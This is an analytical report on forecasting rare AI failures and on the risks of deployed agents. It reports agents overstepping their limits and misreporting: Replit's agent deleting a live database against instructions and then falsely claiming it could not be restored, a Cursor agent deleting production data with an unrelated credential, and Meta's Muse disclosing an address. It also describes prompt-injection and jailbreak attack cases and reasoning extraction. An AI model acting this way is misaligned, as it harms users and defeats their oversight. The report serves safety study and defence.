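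Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on the company's own models. They had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling whole answers takes much more computation.

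When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, it did so 72% of the time, and its average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Because most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by much more than 50, although the probabilities involved were mostly tiny. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The first method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one. A developer who relies on an underestimate may release a system that should have been held back.

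They ran a smaller check with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and got an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave it roles such as sales assistant or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. This is the closest they came to testing agents, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act.

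### Where the forecasts break down

The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were about three orders of magnitude bigger than the tests. Going from 1,000 tests to 12 billion requests a week is a jump of about seven orders of magnitude. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking this in advance would require billions of test requests. They drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, so they did not study distribution shift or adversaries who adapt their requests to the model.

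In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that the method can fail on real users' requests. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

They trace such errors to the assumptions that the tail stays straight out to the scale of deployment and that the test includes the kinds of request that will turn out worst. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million tests would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion real requests would contain about a hundred. A line fitted to those tests would describe only the common requests. If a model's behaviour on those reveals little about its behaviour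 on the rare ones, a better method of fitting the line cannot help.

Even a small increase in scale can make a forecast based on testing far too low. In one case, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose because the error was large, they randomly split 2,300 toxic prompts into 250 for the test and 2,050 to simulate deployment. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the simulated deployment was only about eight times the size of the test.

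Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line used to forecast them. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the median improvement was a factor of 3.3. But the training set must still include the rare kind of request, so the remedy doesn't help with situations that nobody has collected.

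### How use drifts away from the tests

A test that matches use on the day of release may stop matching it later. In the simplest case, new inputs arrive while the right response to each input stays the same. For example, the email assistant may launch in another country and begin to receive that country's court notices.

New technical conditions can have a similar effect. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) tested a fixed set of instructions, derived from one research agent's past runs, with different models and settings. With Qwen3-32B and a context window of about 128,000 tokens, searches per task rose from 5.9 to 15.7, and the share of runs that repeated an identical search rose from 17% to 39%. With a 32,000-token window, the changes were smaller and could have been due to chance. The experiment was exploratory and the effects on accuracy were mixed, but an agent that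 searches more often costs more to run and has more opportunities to go wrong.

In other cases the inputs look the same but the right response changes. If a tax office never puts payment links in its emails, the assistant should treat such a link as a sign of fraud. If the office then starts to include links, the assistant will delete genuine payment demands. Training it on more old mail would make this worse, because payment links in that mail were signs of fraud.

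Companies may not notice when an agent's performance changes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose performance changed when its developers had recorded no new release. A change in who was reviewing the agent's work had also hidden a real improvement in its scores. A company that reran its tests only when it shipped a new version would have missed the changes between releases and misread the improvement.

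Deployment can also change the inputs or the right responses. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges high interest to those it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model θ with the lowest average error on a fixed distribution of data, D. In the bank's case, the distribution depends on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ).

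Banks often respond by retraining the model on the latest data. Suppose a certain kind of borrower would be 20 percentage points more likely to default than others even at the same interest rate, and each extra point the model predicts raises the true risk by a fifth of a point. The first model predicts 20 extra points, and the true figure becomes 24. The second model predicts 24, and the true figure becomes 24.8. After a few rounds, the prediction and the true figure are both about 25. The model is now accurate, but partly because it caused some of the defaults it predicts.

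Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if the measure of error is smooth and strongly bowl-shaped and the data don't change too much when the model changes slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A large language model's training error isn't bowl-shaped, so the guarantee doesn't cover an email assistant. They also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) points out that different groups learn about a model and adapt to it at different speeds, so the data can keep shifting even if nobody changes the model.

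Agents can also change the conditions in which other agents operate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers compete for scarce slots, they have to respond faster, and their strategies have adapted. The original test result is out of date even if the agent still works as it did. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the tests regularly and measuring the agent against its own earlier behaviour. A hundred million people with booking agents might change how restaurants release their tables, but a developer can't observe that change in a trial with a hundred people, because so few users will not cause it.

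### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

With a very large user base, even a rare situation can involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the numbers at 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

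These numbers are uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would produce 400,000 false alarms a week, which is most of the 560,000. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures describe the distress people expressed in conversations, but they do not show whether ChatGPT caused it or how often it responded badly.

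OpenAI gave an estimate of how often the situation occurs, f(s) in the sum for expected harm, but not of the failure rate, p(s). It reports that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% for self-harm and for severe mental health symptoms, but without the starting rate, outsiders can't work out how many remained. On more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI picked those conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give the number of failures.

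Experts can also disagree about which responses count as failures. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate responses, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A developer can't reach a one-in-a-million failure rate through testing if experts disagree about one response in four.

The announcement nevertheless supports the premise, because ChatGPT's user base was so large that symptoms of psychosis and mania were common in absolute terms before OpenAI routinely tested for them. OpenAI had long tested its models for suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it said it was adding emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies, including psychosis and mania, to its standard tests for future releases. OpenAI estimated that symptoms of these two conditions already appeared among hundreds of thousands of users every week.

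### Does scale make alignment harder, or only multiply harm?

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that scale multiplies harm without making alignment harder, because the model that serves a billion people is the same one that served 100 testers, and it fails at the same rate on the same requests. The critic could add that the model's benefits grow along with its failures.

As with the tolerance T, the answer depends on whether people judge the risk to each user or the total harm. People judge everyday errors by the risk to each user, so the critic is right about those errors.

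When people judge an assistant by its total number of failures, it has to fail less often as use grows, and the developer needs more evidence that it does. Suppose a regulator will tolerate 12 cases a week in which the assistant sends somebody's medical records to a stranger. At 12 million requests a week, the limit is one case per million requests, and the developer needs 3 million tests without a failure to support the claim that the assistant meets it. At 12 billion requests a week, the limit is one case per billion, and the developer needs 3 billion such tests.

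The assumption that more users will make "the same requests" is also doubtful, because new users bring new situations. They probably bring fewer as the user base grows. Going from 100 testers to a million users adds many languages, occupations and legal systems, whereas going from 500 million to a billion is likely to add fewer. Much of the extra technical difficulty may therefore arise well before a system has a billion users.

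A model update can also spread a fault to all users at once, as happened in April 2025 when OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Suppose 1,000 companies share the market equally and each has a 1% chance of shipping a bad update in a given month. About ten of them will do so, affecting 1% of users. If a single company with the same 1% chance serves everybody, all users will be affected in about one month out of 100. The expected number of affected users is the same in both cases, but banks that can reverse a steady trickle of mistaken payments may be unable to cope with a hundred times as many in one day.

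Sienicki and Sienicki argue that when institutions depend on shared models, failures may be correlated instead of isolated. Agents can also act together when none of them is faulty. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which shopping agents all switch to an insurer after a small price cut. The insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all leave for the next one. As a precedent, they cite the crash of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a temporary loss of roughly $1 trillion on American stock markets.

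An update can introduce a fault for every user in a day, but the company can also fix it that quickly, which a maker of cars or medical devices can't do. Fast repair helps less when an agent has already sent payments by the time anyone notices the fault. Frequent updates also make it harder to build up evidence about rare failures, since 100,000 tests of the old model without a failure are only indirect evidence about the new one. A company that releases a new model every few weeks to keep up with its rivals has to gather much of that evidence again each time.

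## Adversarial users and hostile content

Unlike ordinary users, attackers look for weak spots. A thief who discovers that the email assistant mishandles one odd kind of invoice will send it invoices of that kind. The failure rate on ordinary mail may still be accurate, but it is almost useless for predicting whether the thief will succeed.

### From the average to the worst case

An average-case standard weights each input by how often it occurs in ordinary use. A worst-case standard ignores frequency and takes the highest failure rate among all the inputs an attacker could produce. If p(x) is the chance that the assistant fails on input x, and w(x) is the share of ordinary traffic that x makes up, then:

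**average case = Σ w(x) × p(x)**

**worst case = the largest p(x) among the inputs an attacker can produce**

Suppose an assistant gets one kind of message wrong nine times in ten, and only one message in a billion is of that kind. These errors add less than one failure per billion messages to the average failure rate, but the worst-case failure rate is 90%. Handling all the other messages better would lower the average without changing the worst case.

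Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that defences for language models should be tested against the same kind of attacker. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. In a contest, over 500 participants broke the defences in every scenario, while the fixed attacks worked in none.

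Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone, whereas companies usually combine several. They also tested whether an attacker could break a defence, but not how much it would cost. A thief who hopes to make £200 from an inbox won't pay for days of computing to break into it, so most real attacks are probably weaker than the worst case. But an attack that works on a million inboxes could justify the expense.

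### What a hundred attempts can do

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success each time. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, it is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

for n attempts that each succeed with probability p. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has an even chance of success after 69 attempts. To keep the total chance over 100 attempts down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the rate per attempt to about 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement.

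Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat cited figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for an agent that worked through a graphical interface. Without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. At a 17.8% success rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have included a success. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts helped less than the formula predicts. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, as Nasr and colleagues did.

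Selling an agent to the public also lets attackers practise on it. An attacker can subscribe to the full agent, try a thousand messages on their own account, and send strangers only the one that worked. Even if that message succeeded only 0.2% of the time, sending it once to each of a million users would compromise 2,000 of them. The company can watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and change the model, so attackers can't count on unlimited practice or on an old attack continuing to work.

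### The user as attacker and the user as victim

In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, for example to get instructions for a weapon, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Nasr and colleagues note that jailbreaks usually involve content harmful to the public, whereas injections harm particular people, whose agents leak their data, change their files or send messages they never approved.

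A company has some control over users who misuse its product. It can suspend their accounts, ask for identification, or limit risky functions to approved customers, as OpenAI does with the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. An outsider who uses prompt injection needs no account and can attack just by knowing the victim's email address or owning a web page that the agent will visit.

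Prompt injection is hard to rule out because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent has just opened as a single sequence of text. Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. For example, a programmer can pass a command and a customer's name to a database separately, and the database will never run the name as a command. Developers can label outside text and train the model to give it less weight, but the label is only more text, and the training doesn't guarantee that the model will do so. According to Superalign, a blog on AI security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned for this reason that prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model.

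Even a perfect label would not fully solve the problem, because people want their agents to act on some of the requests in their mail. If a landlord asks for a meter reading by Friday, the user of the full agent will expect it to reply. A stranger posing as the landlord can ask for bank details in much the same form. To treat the two messages differently, the agent has to work out what its user would want and whether the sender is genuine.

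OpenAI took a similar long-term view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to keep reducing the risk. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent. In one attack the model found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and gave it to every Atlas user.

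OpenAI's automated attacker can read reasoning that the company hides from customers, which may help OpenAI find some attacks before outsiders do. But defenders have to find and fix every serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one.

### A public contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results of a month-long public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a forbidden outcome, such as disclosing another patient's medical records.

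The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000, or about 3.4%, got a model to break a rule. Every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour the organisers targeted. The 3.4% is an average over all attempts, many of them poor, so it understates a determined attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

Direct attacks in the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Agents therefore did worst against hidden attacks that sought forbidden actions. This combination matters most for the full agent because it reads strangers' messages and can act on them.

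The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt made the models break the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. After ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. The organisers had picked attacks that had already worked, so these rates apply to an attacker who starts with a good collection. The attacks also worked against two models that had not taken part in the competition. An attack on one company's agent may therefore work on its rivals' agents too, and switching supplier gives a user less protection than it seems to.

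The tools were simulated, and a live product would have had monitoring, account limits and other safeguards around the model. The contest shows how the models behaved under attack, but not how often criminals succeed against live products.

### Lower rates and narrower claims

Anthropic's reported success rates for attacks on its browser agents have fallen sharply. In August 2025, when it began a trial of a browser extension, it reported that 23.6% of test attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios when the model had two added layers of protection, one that scans incoming content and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without those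 layers, 3.7% of attacks succeeded.

Anthropic changed its tests over time, so these figures don't form a single series. Results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, against which attacks often succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface, did not fail once in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Even if real attacks resemble the tested ones, finding no successful attacks in 129 independent scenarios is compatible, by the rule of three, with an attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

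A benchmark from Gray Swan allows a comparison between companies. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models do best in it, but an outside company designed the test. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

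General progress in AI doesn't seem to bring this improvement automatically. OpenAI's newer model was more capable than its older one but had almost the same rate, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* likewise found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Anthropic's gains are therefore more likely to come from work aimed at the problem, which a hurried company can cut without making its product look worse in a demonstration.

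A low attack success rate in one test can also fail to carry over to a new attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code, its programming agent. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this agent that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. He set it up so that the steps the agent chose for itself, in response to an ordinary request, led it to run his code. Because the attack contained no openly hostile instruction, training a model to ignore such instructions might not help much against it. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic says the software was working as designed.

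In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, the outside company PromptArmor also claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits commercially from finding that the danger is large, just as developers benefit from finding that it is small.

### OpenAI's fall from 54.0% to 0.2%

In November 2026, OpenAI reported one of the steepest falls in an attack's success rate. The attack tries to extract protected reasoning, the intermediate text that a model generates before answering and that OpenAI hides from customers. A rival can use this text for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an organised attempt to extract such reasoning that had already begun in the first week of July.

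OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which adaptive automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that the rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that the results pool six attacking models.

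The fall in the success rate shows that a company can block most attacks of one known kind within months, even when the attackers adapt. Adaptive attackers are a stronger test than a fixed list of attacks. But the 0.2% figure is an average across six attacking models, and one of them could have succeeded more often. If five never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, an equally weighted average would still be 0.2%. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and an outsider may think of an approach that none of the six models attempted.

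Part of the improvement comes from changes outside the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse these requests, but it also added classifiers that check inputs and outputs. It changed the developer interface too, which now drops earlier reasoning if someone edits the conversation or switches to an older model, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* explains. The result therefore compares two complete systems and does not measure how much better the new model resists manipulation by itself.

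It is even weaker evidence about other attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra at first resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, so the improvement in one kind of resistance did not carry over to the other. OpenAI never wants to give customers the protected text, so software can look for that text and withhold it. Prompt injection is probably harder to block this way, because an email agent's user may sometimes want it to forward a tax document, and a classifier can't tell from the action alone whether the user or a thief requested it.

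The fall also doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped rivals from copying its models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seemed effective right after distillation failed once the copier trained the new model further. Data that ordinary customers can easily obtain improved reasoning about as much as the full hidden text extracted by more sophisticated attacks. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that in OpenAI's own study, models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and that this advantage could survive further training. Protecting the reasoning may therefore slow some copying without preventing it.

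### Alignment or ordinary security?

Many security engineers see a hijacked agent as deceived rather than disloyal, like a bank clerk who hands money to a skilled impostor. They blame the design that gave such an easily fooled agent so much access. Their remedy is to limit what the agent can reach, which doesn't require a better-aligned model.

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in June 2025 of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker who hijacks an agent with all three can steal the data, so he advises against combining them. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published that October, broadens the third item to include changing things, such as deleting files or making payments. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of the three within a session, and a person should supervise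 any task that needs all three.

Under Meta's rule, the summariser is acceptable because it can read private mail and strangers' messages but can't act on either. A hostile email could still put a falsehood into its digest, but couldn't make the summariser pay an invoice. The drafter needs the user's approval before anything leaves the folder. The full agent breaks the rule, as does an OpenClaw agent running unsupervised on a real inbox.

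Such limits hold no matter what the attacker writes. If ordinary software gives the agent no way to send email, an attack that depends on sending email fails every time. The limit therefore prevents that one harm even in the worst case, which training has not yet achieved. Other harms remain possible, since an agent that reads strangers' content and can change files may damage those files even if it can't access anything private.

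Opponents of the limits reply that they remove much of what makes agents useful. To pay a plumber's bill, the full agent needs all three kinds of access: it has to read a message from outside, look at the user's accounts and send money. OpenAI concedes that the generality that makes browser agents useful also widens the risk. It advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of sites when it doesn't need their accounts, to check its requests for confirmation, and to give it narrow tasks. An agent used this way is closer to the drafter than to the full agent.

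How much usefulness an agent loses to these limits depends on how cleverly engineers apply them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich, describes a system that fixes the agent's plan before it reads any outside content and uses ordinary software to control where each piece of data may go. The system completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks with guaranteed security, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. This modest loss would probably be larger for open-ended errands, in which the agent has to decide what to do next from what it has just read.

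Competition could weaken the limits even if engineers keep their drawbacks small. Users notice every request for approval but not the attacks that the requests prevent, so an agent that asks less often is easier to sell. Heaton reports that in mid-August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic safety check the default in Claude Code, in place of prompts for user approval. The new default removed the human supervision that Meta's rule relies on. The change may have had nothing to do with competition. People who see dozens of prompts a day tend to approve them without reading, and an automatic check may then protect them better.

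Some security limits have survived decades of competition. Browsers still stop one website from reading another's data, and banks still ask customers to confirm a new payee. But these companies have a strong reason to keep the limits. Banks often have to refund the victims of fraud, and a browser maker that let websites read each other's data would soon lose its users. As with early releases, whether such limits last depends largely on who bears the losses.

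A hijacked agent, like Yue's lost instruction, counts as a failure of alignment under this report's broad definition, but it is weak evidence about whether a model will develop goals of its own. OpenAI similarly describes its training against prompt injection as teaching agents to stay aligned with the user's intent. Limits on access do little about jailbreaks where the answer itself is harmful, since the user only has to read it.

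The security engineers seem to be right about agents with narrow jobs, and a company can apply their remedy today. Reid and colleagues list a locked-down operating scope and general-purpose agents as separate settings for agents on the open internet. A company that sells a general-purpose agent has to rely on the model to tell the landlord from the impostor, and impostors can keep trying.

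## Wide permissions: errors that become actions, and the three demands combined

Wide permissions matter even when nobody is attacking, because they turn an agent's ordinary mistakes into actions.

### Review and repair

The full agent acts without the human review that catches most of the drafter's bad replies. Rabanser and colleagues note that a person usually reviews a programming assistant's work before it takes effect, which is why these assistants became popular while they were still unreliable. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

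If nobody catches a mistake before the assistant acts, the harm depends on whether someone can repair it. Most mail programs keep deleted messages for some weeks, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can take back an address once a stranger has read it. Suppose the assistant deletes a tax demand, and losing it would cost the user a £500 penalty. Deleted mail is kept for 30 days, 80% of users notice the loss in time, and recovering the message takes £5 worth of effort. The average harm is then 0.2 × £500 + 0.8 × £5 = £104, about a fifth of what it would be if deletion were permanent, although the model makes as many mistakes as before. If the assistant had instead sent the user's bank details to a thief, noticing a day later would help much less.

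### Errors over many steps

An agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task, and each one is an opportunity to go wrong. If every step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps succeed is

**qⁿ**

An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes a ten-step task without an error about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

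Real steps are rarely independent, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent succeeds. It underestimates agents that notice their own mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them before they matter does about as well as an agent with an error rate of 0.1%. The formula also underestimates success when errors cluster in certain tasks. If an agent never fails on half of its tasks and fails on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about 57% of 100-step tasks without an error.

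The formula gives too high a success rate if the agent gets worse as a session grows longer. An agent that makes errors in 1% of its first 50 steps and 3% of the next 50 completes about 13% of its 100-step tasks without an error. This can happen when the software condenses a session that has become too long, as it did with Yue's inbox.

An early error can also spoil the steps that follow. An agent that mistakes the live database for a copy at step 5 may carry out the next 95 steps competently on the live one. Those steps don't change the chance of a perfect run, because the run had already failed at step 5, but they make the failure far more damaging.

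### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in all these ways. Rabanser and colleagues therefore split their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates a customer service desk where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical settings. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time.

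| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost similar amounts | Outcomes varied in all models. Agents chose similar actions but often in a different order. |
| Robustness | How much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Most models coped well with faults and new formats. Rewording still upset many of them. |
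| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both | Confidence matched success rates better in newer models. Its ability to separate successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violation does | The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

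Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. An agent can therefore improve on average while its user still cannot tell which tasks it will get wrong.

The gap between accuracy and reliability has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must score at least 0.96 on consistency of outcomes, because it fails too rarely for its outcomes to vary much. The finding therefore applies to agents that still fail fairly often, and greater capability could eventually close much of the gap. The finding also comes from two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to their tools for each. Still, the customer service tasks are close to what companies want agents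 to do alone, and if an agent issues a wrong refund, somebody else has to reverse it.

### From reading to acting

People are increasingly installing tools that let agents act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into tools for reading data, reasoning about it, and acting, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Human experts agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

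Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. They made up only 36% of the tools published, so people downloaded them disproportionately often. Among tools from registered companies, action tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads. General-purpose tools, which may give an agent control of a whole browser or computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of action tools.

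Most of this activity is in software development, and most action tools are for medium-stakes work. The main exception is finance, where the number of packages with a payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads show what people installed but not what their agents then did. Stein could match only about a fifth of the packages to download data, and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. Someone who installs a package to read a calendar therefore also counts as a user of its tool for deleting appointments. That person has probably given the agent the ability to delete appointments, so the figures are a better guide to permissions than to actions.

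### Four accidents with real accounts

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's programming agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him he could not restore the data.

The model was directly at fault, since it broke a clear instruction and then gave a false account of the damage. But the agent also had permission to alter live data, and Replit's software did not keep a separate database for development. Replit added that separation afterwards. Had it been in place earlier, it would have protected the live records even from a model that ignored instructions.

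In Summer Yue's case, in February 2026, the main cause was the surrounding software, which lost an instruction that the model then could not follow. Because the agent had permission to delete mail, the lost instruction led to damage. It is less clear why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, so the model may also have contributed.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said a Cursor programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details failed. The agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds. The volume held the live data, and Railway kept the backups in the same place.

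The model guessed that the volume belonged only to the test environment and did not check. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses, but it could delete almost anything. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once, without requiring confirmation. A check by the model, a narrower credential or a confirmation step could each have prevented the deletion. Railway eventually recovered the data.

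The last accident happened in September 2026 to Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars. Muse, Meta's new personal agent, agreed a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit. The buyer arrived at about 9:15, received a reply at 9:27 saying "Yep I'm here!" and left at 9:38.

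Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) reports that Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but told the *Guardian* he had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse arrange the pickup, and Robb had expected it to ask again before a visit.

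The main fault therefore seems to be in the permissions, because one setting covered both sending harmless replies and disclosing a home address. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes this as a gap between permitting a task and approving each action. The false claim that Robb was at home was a separate fault in the model or in the automatic-reply software. These judgements are tentative, since Robb's screenshots don't show why Muse acted as it did.

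A better-aligned model would probably have prevented the loss at Replit and might have prevented the one at PocketOS. It would have helped Yue less, because Yue's instruction had disappeared from the session. Each agent had more power than its task required, so narrower permissions would have helped in all four cases.

### Reports without a denominator

These four accidents show that such failures happen, but not how often. Larger collections have the same limitation. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) analyses 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues on the programming site GitHub, all about the security of OpenClaw. Calculating a failure rate from these 342 reports would require knowing how many OpenClaw agents were running and for how long. For accidental deletions, the best denominator would be the number of times an agent had a chance to delete something.

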